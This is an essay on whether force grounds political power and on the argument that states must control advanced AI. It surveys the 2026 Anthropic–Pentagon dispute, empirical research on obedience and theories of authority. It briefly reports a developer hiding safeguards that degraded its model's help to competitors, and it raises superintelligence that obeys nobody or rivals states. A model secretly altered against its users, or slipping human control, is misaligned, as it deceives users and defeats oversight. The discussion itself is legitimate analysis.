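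Arendt's claim that violence can never create power also looks too strong. The Allies imposed new governments on West Germany and Japan after defeating them in 1945, and within a generation most citizens of both countries supported those governments. Arendt could answer that the citizens created this power themselves by taking part in the new institutions, and that the bombing only removed the old regimes. That is fair, but the new institutions would not have existed without the bombing and the occupation. La Boétie had noticed the same pattern four centuries earlier, in which a generation subdued by force is followed by one that obeys willingly.

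Of the three claims, the one about how government works holds up best, though in a weaker form than the slogan suggests. Large states probably cannot do without force, and some can hold down a hostile population with little else. But they always need people who will use that force, and those people act on their beliefs, including their beliefs about each other. The claim about conquest is often true but doesn't settle the other two, and the moral claim fails. Police and missiles could therefore make a ban on AI effective only if enough inspectors, officers and chip suppliers expected one another to uphold it. Even then, force would not give the governments behind the ban the right to impose it.

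## The argument that a state's monopoly of force entitles it to control AI

The claim that power comes from force entered the debate over AI companies in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. This designation excludes a supplier's products from certain government work. Two widely read writers, Ben Thompson and Noah Smith, argued that such a clash was inevitable because no state can let a private company hold as much power as advanced AI may bring.

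### If a company owned nuclear weapons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Thompson, a technology analyst, takes the comparison literally. He writes that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the military, the US government would have every incentive to destroy it. He grants that current models don't yet rival the US military. But if they are heading that way, as Amodei believes, Thompson sees only two options. Either Anthropic accepts a subservient position and leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the President, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

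Smith, an economics blogger and a friend of Amodei's, agrees with Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He writes that a nation-state must have a monopoly on the use of force, because a government that a private militia could defeat can't make laws or keep anyone safe. American law lets citizens own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. A company with sole control of a superintelligence would be much stronger than the owner of one bomb, and Smith says its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth" whether or not he wanted to be.

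Together, the two essays suggest an argument in four steps:

1. A state cannot tolerate a rival centre of force.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI would make the company that controls it such a rival.
3. The state will therefore take control of advanced AI.
4. The state should take control, or at least the company should submit.

Both writers clearly predict that the state will try to take control. Smith thinks it unreasonable to expect any nation-state not to try "in some way" once AI looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. He says Anthropic must either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, and he recommends submitting. That advice leaves open whether the government is behaving well. On X, he said more bluntly that the department was right and Anthropic was wrong. When someone asked what his argument had to do with the supply-chain-risk designation, he answered "Nothing"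 and called Hegseth a thug. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange, with some exasperation, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*.

Thompson's position is less clear. He writes in his essay that it "simply isn't tolerable" for the United States to allow an independent power structure that seeks to escape its control. In an interview on the technology show TBPN, he explained that he meant intolerable to those with power, not to himself. He said the essay was not normative and that he wished he had included that caveat. But in the essay he also tells Anthropic to align itself with reality, says he would rather the US government held this power than Amodei, and calls for new surveillance laws and stronger oversight. Because he both predicted what the government would do and advised the company to give way, readers understandably took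 the prediction as a defence of the government.

### Elected leaders or executives

Thompson quotes a different argument by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, and says that he agrees with it but is not making it himself. Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He points out that even a simple restriction needs interpretation. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide whether an aircraft carrier stationed off a hostile coast counts as defence. If Anthropic decides, it makes military policy without being elected to do so. Luckey told Fortune (2026) that people who want defence companies to go beyond the law in choosing their customers are really asking for a "corporatocracy".

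Luckey makes a better moral argument than Thompson, because he gives a reason why the government should decide. His argument also applies to fewer governments. A military junta has guns but no elections, so it could use Thompson's reasoning but not Luckey's.

Still, Luckey's argument doesn't obviously favour the Pentagon. Two elected administrations had already accepted Anthropic's two restrictions. Joe Biden's agreed to them first, and Donald Trump's did so again in an expanded contract in July 2025. Congress had not voted to overrule either decision. The technology writer John Gruber reads Thompson's essay as a case against rule by corporations, but he also complains that Congress was absent from the affair (Gruber 2026).

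Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also objects that Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean two different things: letting elected leaders run the military, and having to work on whatever those leaders want (Wiblin 2026). Wiblin thinks a right to refuse such work is essential to democracy. That goes a little far, since democracies have conscripted soldiers and commandeered factories in wartime. But they usually did so under statutes, and objectors could read the law and go to court.

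### Ball's defence of private property

Dean Ball, a Republican whom Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* describes as a former AI adviser to Trump, says in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that the government has a point, because it doesn't sound right for private companies to limit the military's use of technology. But he adds that defence contracts routinely contain such limits. Some restrict operations, such as by barring a system's use in certain countries. Others are technical, as when a manufacturer says that a fighter jet is not certified above a certain altitude and flying higher voids the warranty. Ball thinks Anthropic's terms were more like telling the air force that it may not fly that high. He says the military probably shouldn't accept such terms and companies probably shouldn't try to set them. He also reports the department's worry that Anthropic's restrictions might reach it through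 other contractors that build their products on Claude.

Ball objects to how the government responded to these problems. It could have cancelled the contract and publicly explained why, or written a procurement rule forbidding contractors on classified work from imposing policy restrictions or accepting them from their suppliers. Instead, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which would have cut the company off from its cloud providers and chip suppliers. Ball thinks Hegseth almost certainly lacked the power to do this, but that every company in America would still understand that it had to do business on the government's terms or lose the business.

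Ball asks readers to imagine the military demanding that Google sell it everyone's search history or receive the same designation. The government would pay for the data, but Google could not set terms or refuse, and Ball says private property would then no longer exist. The comparison is fair, because owners must obey general laws about their property but have little right to it if the state can ruin them for refusing to sell.

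Ball's reply would succeed even if Thompson and Luckey are right that the government should have the last word, because a government can be entitled to make a rule without being entitled to destroy a company that broke no rule. Anthropic also could not have stayed out of trouble by learning the rules in advance, which is Yudkowsky's test, because the government punished it for insisting on terms the government had signed.

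Thompson and Ball agree that Congress should pass a law to settle the matter, though Ball says the idea of passing one is "increasingly a joke". Thompson told TBPN that he understands this pessimism, but that people who give up on legislation are choosing to let an unelected executive decide. Ball could answer that giving up on legislation also lets Hegseth decide alone. Ball warns against assuming that democratic control and government control are the same.

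### Why only Anthropic?

If the argument from the monopoly of force is sound, it applies to every leading developer. OpenAI and Google were also building increasingly powerful models, and signing a contract that suits the government better does not make a company less dangerous. Wiblin says that a government that really feared private nuclear-level weapons would look at the whole industry, propose legislation, worry about leaks to China, and try to keep AI researchers on its side. The Trump administration instead punished one company, Anthropic. According to Wiblin, it also accepted termination conditions from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic. A reader of TheZvi quotes Ball as saying that people who make the argument should acknowledge that it implies nationalising all the labs.

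Thompson has a possible answer, because he objects to a power structure that is "expressly seeking to assert independence". On this view, a mercenary company becomes a rival to the state when it chooses its own wars instead of taking orders. But an obedient company may change its mind once it is stronger. Thompson provided evidence for this worry in June, in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. Anthropic had released its Fable model with hidden safeguards that made it less effective at helping to build competing frontier models. It soon backed down and promised to disclose such interventions. Thompson took the episode as proof that the company could and would secretly alter its models to get the policies it wanted. Any developer could do the same, including one that cooperates fully with the Pentagon.

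### Testing the steps

The argument's first step, that a state cannot tolerate a rival centre of force, drops the word "legitimate" from Weber's definition of the state. Smith writes only of a monopoly on the use of force. Weber's state can license others to use force, so a private company with permission can build fighter jets or employ armed guards without threatening the monopoly. Weber was describing what people believe, so restoring the word wouldn't give the state a moral right to its monopoly. But it does show that a government can weaken its own position by using force in ways people think lawless. Thompson nearly says this. He told TBPN that all laws depend on the agreement of the governed to follow them, but then went further than Hume would have by adding that the final say belongs to "those who successfully inflict violence".

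Refusing to supply the military is also not a use of force. It can be dangerous if soldiers have come to depend on the product, which is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. States sometimes put up with such dependence. The political scientist Henry Farrell recalls, in Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?*, that a senior Pentagon official once had to plead with Elon Musk to keep Ukraine's satellite internet on for a few weeks while a contract was arranged. The United States negotiated even though it found this humiliating.

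A company that alone controlled a superintelligence could plausibly rival the state, but this is much less plausible for a company with weaker AI. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* gives two reasons to doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. AI has thousands of peaceful uses, so it resembles industrialisation more than a bomb, and free countries dealt with the weapons that industry made possible without giving the government every factory. Several companies can also build AI, so the government can buy from a competitor. Patel concedes that if one company had an insurmountable lead and might take over the world, it would be unacceptable for that company to be private.

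But he doubts that a government would be a safer owner. A government already has a monopoly of force, and AI could give it the robot soldiers that worried Arendt, along with equally obedient officials. East German border guards refused to shoot in 1989, but robot soldiers would have obeyed. If AI is frightening because it lets its owner rule without anyone's cooperation, it is just as frightening when a president controls it.

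The prediction that the state will take control is hard to test because "control" could mean many things. The columnist Ross Douthat, in a piece excerpted in New Savanna's *Big AI vs. Big Government in the 21st Century* (2026), sees one path to de facto nationalisation and another to a de facto corporate takeover of government. He also describes governments seeking a middle course, a veto over AI companies that doesn't destroy their ability to innovate. Thompson's two options for a company, subservience or destruction, leave this out. In October 2026 Anthropic was still a private company and was circulating its draft bill in Congress, which suggests that it had not been forced to choose between the two. Thompson could fairly reply that the models were not yet powerful enough to force the choice.

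The March dispute is not good evidence for the prediction either. TheZvi argues that Hegseth and the White House do not believe AI will soon be anything like a superweapon. The writer Rohit Krishnan replied to Ball that they don't need to believe this, since a government will want control of any technology it finds powerful enough. This may be true, but it makes the argument much broader. As Ball pointed out, it then implies that a company whose product becomes useful should expect the government to take it.

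The argument is weakest where it moves from what the state will do to what it should do. Wiblin accuses Thompson of slipping from describing how powerful actors behave to prescribing how others should react. Smith's recommendation to submit could be prudent, just as it is prudent to give Rousseau's brigand the purse, even if the government has no right to what it demands.

The argument can establish a right only with an added moral premise. Smith begins to supply one when he says that a state needs its monopoly to make laws, ensure public safety and carry out the will of the people. These are good reasons for the state to stop a company from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. But they justify the monopoly by its purposes, so they don't support a government that uses AI to spy on its citizens or to stay in power after losing an election. The justification therefore applies only to governments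 that do these things for their people, even though Smith's prediction covers both republics and dictatorships.

Without such a premise, the argument would justify any seizure by any government. Smith says the issue is not one of law, norms or private property, which leaves no way to distinguish a statute passed after public debate from a threat on social media. In Programmable Mutter, Farrell offers a useful test for Trump's supporters by asking what a future Democratic president could do with the same powers to Musk or to Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir. The government now depends on both men's businesses. Anyone who would call such a use of those powers an outrage needs a principle about how the state may take control, and the monopoly of force doesn't supply one.

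Smith has a separate argument that supports public law much better. He imagines an angry teenager who gets an AI agent to design a deadly virus and have a laboratory post him a sample, and asks why the law regulates guns but not AI agents. This argument rests on danger to the public, so it would justify rules for every developer and user, whether or not anyone threatened the state, and it would apply to government laboratories too.

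The argument from the monopoly of force can be used both by people who want the military to take advanced AI from private hands and by people who want the state to stop anyone from building it. On TBPN, Thompson praised Yudkowsky for being honest about where stopping AI might lead, including to the bombing of data centres. Mowshowitz accepts that no private company should build a "techno-god", but concludes that nobody should until people know how to do it safely.

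The argument suits the first group better. A government that can't tolerate a rival in San Francisco is unlikely to want one in Beijing, so it has a reason to build superintelligence first. As Smith says, his emperor also rules only if the superintelligence obeys him. Supporters of a ban think it would obey nobody. If they are right, a government that seized the system and finished building it would create the rival it was trying to prevent.

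## What historical data and experiments show about force and obedience

Thompson holds that whoever can inflict violence ultimately decides, while Hume and Arendt thought that even violent rulers depend on what people believe. Since the 1980s social scientists have looked for evidence in village histories, counts of uprisings, telephone surveys and games played for money. They have studied very different kinds of obedience. A miner who pays armed men at a roadblock and a driver who keeps to the speed limit at three in the morning are both obeying, but perhaps for different reasons.

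### Bandits who settle down

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that European kings built their states much as gangsters build protection rackets. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it, which often described kings who started wars and taxed their subjects for their defence. The kings were trying to beat their rivals, not to create states. To pay for soldiers, they set up regular taxes and looked after the merchants who could lend to them.

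European kings also had to disarm their own nobles. The Tudors broke up the nobles' private armies and pulled down their fortresses, and Cardinal Richelieu began doing the same in France in the 1620s. But no king had enough soldiers to govern a large population directly. Until the French Revolution, every European government relied on local landowners and magistrates, who might join the next rebellion. Rulers gave many of them titles and tax exemptions to keep them loyal.

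Tilly admits that his essay contains "no evidence worthy of the name". He also says that people can recognise how central force is without believing that authority rests "only" or "ultimately" on violence.

His account doesn't explain why a gangster would govern well. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1993), argues that a bandit can gain more by governing than by looting. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so villagers have little reason to produce anything he could steal. A bandit who stays and keeps other thieves out can take a share every year, and he will collect more if he leaves people enough to make work worthwhile. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who divided China in the 1920s. Feng suppressed other bandits, and most of his subjects apparently preferred him to them despite his heavy taxes.

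The theory also predicts how much such a ruler will do for his subjects. Suppose he takes a third of all income, and a canal would cost him $10 million. If the canal would raise his subjects' income by $40 million, he builds it, because he would collect about $13 million of that. If it would raise their income by only $20 million, he would collect less than $7 million, so he doesn't build it, even though the country as a whole would gain $10 million after the cost. And if he expects to lose power next year, he may gain more by seizing his subjects' oxen now than by leaving them to produce income he won't be there to tax.

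Olson doubts that a large population could create order by agreement. In a band of 50 or 100 people, each family gains a lot from peace, and its cooperation visibly affects what the others do. In a society of a million, each person would bear the whole burden of his own efforts to keep the peace but get about a millionth of the benefit.

In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximising business. Stalin and Mao may have wanted power more than revenue. A ruler with a lot to lose may keep his people poor for fear that a richer and freer society would overthrow him. This is a serious objection to Olson's theory as an account of twentieth-century dictators, but it matters less for a militia that mainly wants money.

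### Coltan, gold and taxes in eastern Congo

Most states formed before anyone kept statistics, so there are no good data on how the first ones began. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, looked for the same process in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government had lost control of large areas and dozens of armed groups competed to control them. Ten surveyors reconstructed the 1995–2013 history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites. They spent a week in each village, where they trained local people as "history specialists", interviewed six to eight households separately and compared the accounts.

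Two sudden changes in world prices, neither caused by armed groups in Congo, gave the study something close to an experiment. In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which used a mineral called coltan, and the price of coltan went from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006. Coltan is harder to hide from a tax collector than gold. A coltan miner digs up around 20 kilograms a day, which porters carry out in sacks, while a gold miner finds a few grams at most, which he can hide or swallow.

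When coltan became valuable, armed groups first fought over it. The share of coltan areas that came under attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000. The winners then settled at the mines, taxed the sacks on their way out and provided security. When gold became valuable, armed groups had no practical way to tax the output, so they settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the money. They sold work permits, collected poll taxes and market-stall taxes, and set up offices and courts to support tax collection. Doubling the world price of gold raised an index of armed control and protection in those villages by a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much places and years typically differ). Doubling the coltan price raised a similar index at the mines by about half as much. Neither effect is huge, but both fit Olson's theory that bandits govern where it is profitable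 to do so.

The study covers 615 episodes in which an armed group controlled a village. It is most useful for its data on legitimacy, because households reported whether they had seen each armed ruler as legitimate. It also tracked their welfare through cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village.

| Who controlled the village | Share of episodes | Episodes in which households saw it as legitimate | Household welfare |
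|---|---|---|---|
| Village self-defence militia | 18% | 75% | no clear change |
| Regional militia | 19% | 20% | higher |
| Groups tied to foreign ethnic interests | 37% | 17% | no clear change |
| Members of the Congolese army, taxing illegally | 26% | 69% | higher |

Households' approval depended on more than who made them better off. Regional militias were good for welfare, but few villagers thought these militias had a right to rule. Village militias won approval without any measurable benefit, perhaps because 93% of their members belonged to the village chief's ethnic group. The soldiers, who were running private rackets, may have gained some approval from wearing the state's uniform.

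All these groups collected taxes, even those that hardly anyone accepted, which is good evidence that armed men can get people to comply without perceived legitimacy. But some of the groups evidently thought legitimacy was worth pursuing. One militia had 2,377 members and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages in 2017. It had 2,028 Kalashnikov-type rifles, but it also had an anthem and a legal system, and it ran campaigns to persuade villagers of its mission.

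The data have obvious weaknesses. The surveyors worked between 2012 and 2015, so some people were describing events from almost twenty years earlier. Armed groups also choose which villages to occupy, and may pick those that are about to prosper. To check for this, Sánchez de la Sierra used a 2003 peace agreement that made several groups withdraw for reasons that had little to do with any one village. The groups also borrowed from earlier governments. The militia with the anthem, for example, used tax tokens much like those of the Belgian colonial state.

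Olson's prediction about rulers who expect to lose power held up in the same region. In *On the Ends of the State*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues found that when a military operation stopped rebels from taxing villages, the rebels plundered the people they had taxed. When the state negotiated with rebels instead, they did not turn to plunder, but the state lost legitimacy and new rebel groups appeared, presumably because others saw that rebellion led to a deal.

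### How unarmed campaigns bring governments down

Unarmed movements can also remove governments. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan reported that mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than twice as often as mainly violent ones. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede. In an earlier article, they had put the success rates at 53% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones.

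Their explanation is close to La Boétie's. More people will join a boycott than a guerrilla army, because a boycott is less dangerous and needs less commitment. A large and varied crowd puts more pressure on the regime, and is more likely to include relatives and neighbours of the people who run it. Some officials, business owners and soldiers then stop cooperating with the regime.

The comparison became one of the best-known findings in political science, and critics have challenged it on several grounds. Some campaigns are hard to classify. The movement against apartheid relied heavily on strikes and boycotts, but the African National Congress also had an armed wing. Missing cases are probably a bigger problem, because historians record guerrilla wars even when they fail, while a peaceful movement that ended after a few marches may leave little trace. When Fabrice Lehoucq checked South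 America, he found 13 campaigns that the dataset had left out. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded.

Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much such omissions matter. He re-ran the book's eight main statistical models, which compare campaigns while holding constant features such as the country's population and how democratic its government was. In three of them, nonviolence had no statistically significant effect. The printed table had marked all three as highly significant, though according to a footnote this referred to the combined effect of nonviolence and the number of participants. He then took the most thorough model that still showed an effect, which covered 134 campaigns, and added invented failures modelled on real ones. Adding one nonviolent failure was usually enough to make the effect statistically insignificant.

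That result came from a harsh test of nonviolence, because the model held the number of participants constant, and attracting participants is the main way that nonviolence is supposed to work. When Dworschak dropped that variable, the effect became larger and survived more added failures, though an unmeasured difference between the campaigns might still explain it. He concludes that the statistics are inconclusive, and does not claim that violence works better.

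The argument continued in 2026. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book had misreported some results in its own favour and that others changed under modest and reasonable adjustments. They too say that their findings are "not evidence that nonviolence backfires". Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables in April. In August they defended their work in a paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". The claim that peaceful campaigns have a large advantage everywhere now looks overstated. Even a robust correlation could arise because people choose peaceful methods when a regime is already close to collapse.

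Success has also become rarer. According to Chenoweth's figures in Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones succeeded after 2010. On these numbers, the gap between the two methods grew in relative terms because armed revolts did even worse. Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010.

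Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline in nonviolent campaigns' success to smarter government responses and to changes in the movements themselves. Greater brutality doesn't seem to be the main reason. Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, up from 80% before, but that mass killings of their members had become less common. *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), written by two people who train activists, argues that movements have come to rely on street protest and neglected other kinds of noncooperation. If that is right, it supports La Boétie, because street protest does not by itself deprive a ruler of anyone's services.

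According to Borbáth and Dollbaum, Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts found in 2022 that nonviolent campaigns by excluded ethnic minorities succeed less often than those by other groups. One plausible reason is that soldiers find it easier to shoot at people they don't regard as their own.

The critics who dispute these percentages accept that unarmed crowds have sometimes brought down governments with armies. That fact matters more than the percentages in judging the claim that power rests on force. Arendt and Hume would expect it, but they would also have to acknowledge that most governments facing such crowds since 2010 have survived.

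### Why people obey when nobody is watching

Most obedience is routine compliance with everyday laws. In the spring of 1984, interviewers working for the psychologist Tom Tyler telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents and asked how often they broke six laws, including those against speeding, littering, drunk driving and shoplifting. They interviewed 804 of them again a year later.

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler reports that people who felt obliged to obey the law, and who supported the police and courts, said they broke it less often, even after he controlled for how likely they thought they were to be caught. The perceived risk of being caught explained little. Believing that an offence was wrong explained more than either that risk or this sense of obligation and support. He also found that people judged the authorities largely by whether their procedures were fair, so someone who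 lost in court might still respect the law if he felt that the judge had listened.

Tyler interviewed people twice, so he could see whether their opinions changed after an encounter with the police. But the study relied on people admitting offences to a stranger by telephone, and the offences were minor. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep, who reviewed the research in 2017, made a more basic objection. They accepted that people who think the police are fair also tend to obey the law, but found no convincing evidence that the opinion causes the obedience. A respectful upbringing could produce both, or breaking the law could lower people's opinion of the police, because offenders meet the police more often and in worse circumstances.

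Randomised trials can deal with that objection, and their results are mixed. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues had police use a courteous script at some randomly chosen roadside breath tests and the usual brisk routine at the others. The script explained the purpose of the test and asked drivers for their views. Drivers who heard it thought better of the police, although only about one driver in eight returned the questionnaire. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland in 2013 and 2014. It did not improve drivers' opinions of the police in general, and drivers in the courteous group were less satisfied with how officers treated them.

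In a larger American trial, published in 2022, David Weisburd and colleagues gave some police officers 40 hours of training in fair treatment and assigned them at random to half of 120 high-crime spots in three cities. The trained officers behaved more respectfully and made far fewer arrests, and recorded crime was 14% lower in their spots than in the others. Residents, however, did not rate the police as more legitimate. Fair treatment may therefore reduce crime, but this trial gives little support to Tyler's explanation of how it does so.

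In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's police, leaving only an unarmed, improvised watch for the rest of the war. Robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month to about a hundred. Embezzlement, where the victim usually knows who did it, showed no similar increase. Conditions were unusual, since the country was occupied and the war was in its last winter. Only a small minority of Danes became robbers, but they made the city much more dangerous. The danger from such a minority is why Hart thought that law-abiding people need assurance that others will be punished for breaking the law.

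Danish taxpayers provide better evidence from peacetime. In a study published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues took a sample of more than 40,000 people and had the authorities audit a randomly chosen half. People hid almost none of the income that their employers and banks had already reported to the tax office, but about two fifths of the income that nobody else reported. Danes trust their government more than most people do, so trust alone evidently doesn't make people pay. Fear may not be the main reason either, since an employee whose salary the tax office already knows has hardly any opportunity to cheat.

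### Experiments on where an enforcer gets its power

The most famous experiments on obedience used no force. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give a man electric shocks, which were fake, whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. In one version 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts, though the experimenter could do nothing to them if they refused. Only about a fifth went that far when the orders came from someone who appeared to be another volunteer, so the position of the person giving orders made a large difference. However, some volunteers probably realized the shocks were fake. Gina Perry and colleagues reexamined Milgram's records in 2020 and found that those who believed the shocks were real had been more likely to stop.

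Milgram's experimenter had a position of authority but could not penalize disobedience. In an experiment published in 2011, Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman studied enforcers who had both a position and the power to punish. The participants were 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. Each farmer received some money and decided how much to keep and how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers topped up and divided equally. A selfish player would put in nothing and still collect an equal share. In some groups, a monitor could fine people. The researchers chose some monitors by lottery and let the farmers elect the others.

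In an experimental game, farmers contributed more when a monitor could fine them, and more still when they had elected the monitor themselves. The effect of electing the monitor remained after the researchers controlled for how much the monitors punished and for their personal characteristics. The farmers who deferred most to authority in the game also tended to cooperate more in their real cooperatives, which is some evidence that the game reflected behavior outside it.

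Eric Dickson, Sanford Gordon and Gregory Huber studied support for enforcers in a laboratory experiment published in 2015. An enforcer could punish one player after everybody had decided how much to contribute. The other players could then help or hinder the punishment, as witnesses can talk to the police or refuse. When players could see what the enforcer was doing, they helped more if the enforcer received a fixed salary than if he kept the fines. This held even when helping cost and earned them the same under both arrangements. When they could see less, support for the salaried enforcer fell, which suggests that paying officials a salary wins less support when people can see less of what they do.

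An elected monitor might do well because cooperative groups elect better monitors. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman addressed a similar problem with rules in an experiment published in 2010. Students played a game in which each could gain by cheating a cooperative partner, and then voted on whether to introduce a fine for doing so. Sometimes the computer overrode the vote and decided at random whether the fine would apply. The researchers could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group had chosen it or the computer had imposed it. Those who had voted for the fine cooperated roughly 40% more often when their group had chosen it.

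A vote is one way to make a rule acceptable, but whether it is the best way may depend on what people are used to. In a related experiment in China, published in 2017, Björn Vollan and colleagues found that participants cooperated more under a rule imposed from above than under one their group had voted for. People with more authoritarian values accounted for much of the difference.

### From farmers to AI companies

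Laboratory and field studies both show that enforcement matters but isn't the only thing that does. They differ on how much perceived legitimacy matters. Elections and votes had clear effects in the games, while the American police trial cut crime without changing what residents thought of the police, and Congolese militias collected taxes from people who thought the militias had no right to them. Part of the reason may be that laboratory games remove almost every other influence on obedience. A student with $20 at stake and no history with the other players has little to go on except how the rule came about, while a villager has to consider the militia's rifles.

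None of these people had much in common with the head of an AI company. The closest evidence on businesses comes from John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai, who interviewed the managers of 410 Australian nursing homes in the late 1980s. The managers' beliefs about how severe the penalties were did little to explain whether they followed the regulations. Homes whose inspectors had treated the managers as trustworthy later improved more. But unlike a nursing home, an AI company may hope to make a trillion dollars by breaking the rules, and may be able to move to another country. Such a company has much more reason to weigh the gains from breaking the rules against the risks, so penalties and the odds of detection should matter more to it than they did to Tyler's respondents.

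Tyler's strongest predictor might work against a ban. Almost everyone in Chicago already thought shoplifting was wrong. But many AI developers believe their work will cure diseases and make the world rich, and some think it would be wrong to leave it to a less careful competitor. They might obey a law they disagree with if the procedure were fair, but we can learn little from the surveys about people who believe that much depends on their disobedience.

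The study of Danish taxes suggests that relying on records the company doesn't control would be more practical. Chip makers know how many chips they have sold and power companies know how much electricity a data centre uses, so governments could collect both figures without trusting the developer. A forbidden project would also need engineers, any of whom could report it. If they behave like the players in the 2015 experiment, they will be more willing to help an agency that gains nothing from the penalties than to help a government that confiscates forbidden models and then uses them itself.

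States are even further from these samples, since nobody monitors them and few of them vote on the rules that others want to impose. A country that refused to join an AI treaty would be like a player facing the computer's fine. Olson's argument about small groups is more encouraging for treaty negotiators than his argument about large ones. If the United States and China are the countries most able to build superintelligence, each would get a large share of the benefit from stopping, and each would know that its own cheating would probably end the other's restraint. They would be more like two families in a hunting band than two strangers in a city. But the families could see what each other was doing, while neither government can see inside the other's data centres unless the other lets inspectors in.

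## Who has the right to coerce: theories of political authority

Experiments can show whether a developer is likely to obey a ban, but not whether she ought to obey it or whether a government may punish her if she doesn't. Philosophers' answers to those last two questions differ most over people who sincerely disagree with a law, so it helps to apply each theory to the same dissenter.

Suppose an engineer named Nora runs an AI company in California. Congress has made it a crime, punishable by prison, to train any model above a compute threshold. Nora has read the arguments that superintelligence could kill everyone, and she believes the danger is imaginary. She wants to train a model ten times over the limit because she thinks it would help cure diseases.

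Murder is wrong whether or not a law forbids it. Nora thinks nothing but the law counts against her training run, so she has a duty to stop only if people ought to obey a law because it is the law, whatever they think of it. Philosophers usually understand the duty to obey this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), though they also think stronger moral reasons can override it.

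The state might be justified in punishing Nora even if she had no such duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Arthur Applbaum thinks a legitimate state can make people liable to its control without thereby obliging them to obey.

### Consent and fair play

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can have authority over them without their consent. Hardly anyone has signed a contract with the state, so he counted merely being in its territory as tacit consent. Hume replied that, by the same reasoning, a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

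The American philosopher A. John Simmons accepts Locke's premise that political authority requires consent, but agrees with Hume that living in a country doesn't amount to consenting to its government. He concludes that existing states have no authority over most of their citizens. On his view, an immigrant who swore an oath of citizenship may have a duty to obey the state, while a native-born citizen who never consented has none.

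Some philosophers have tried to defend consent theory against such objections. Harry Beran proposed that states formally ask their citizens to accept the law, and set aside some territory for those who refuse. But people who would have to leave home to refuse aren't choosing very freely. David Estlund argues that a refusal can be void, just as an agreement to become a slave is void. If it would be wrong for someone to withhold consent, they have the same duty as if they had given it. This seems to make consent unnecessary, since whatever makes the refusal wrong could by itself oblige them to obey.

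Even if Simmons is right that the state has no authority over Nora, it may still stop her training run if the run really would put other people in serious danger. A state with no authority over a murderer may still stop him, because everyone has a duty not to murder. Nora's sincerity doesn't make the run any safer, though it may affect how much we blame her.

The fair play theory of political authority does not require consent. H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own liberty under common rules, they have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. If Nora's competitors have stopped training large models and she carries on, she is taking advantage of them.

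Robert Nozick objected to the principle of fair play with a story. Your neighbours set up a public entertainment system and assign each resident a day to run it. You have sometimes enjoyed the broadcasts from your window, but you never agreed to take part. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes. Simmons adds that people can't refuse benefits such as national defence, so receiving them doesn't show that they have accepted them.

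George Klosko replies that entertainment is too trivial to prove the point. He thinks people owe their share when a benefit is indispensable and worth the burden of providing it, and when both the benefit and the burden are fairly distributed. Protection from extinction would be indispensable, but Nora denies that her competitors' restraint protects her from anything. If she is right, their restraint has given her only a business opportunity, which is not indispensable.

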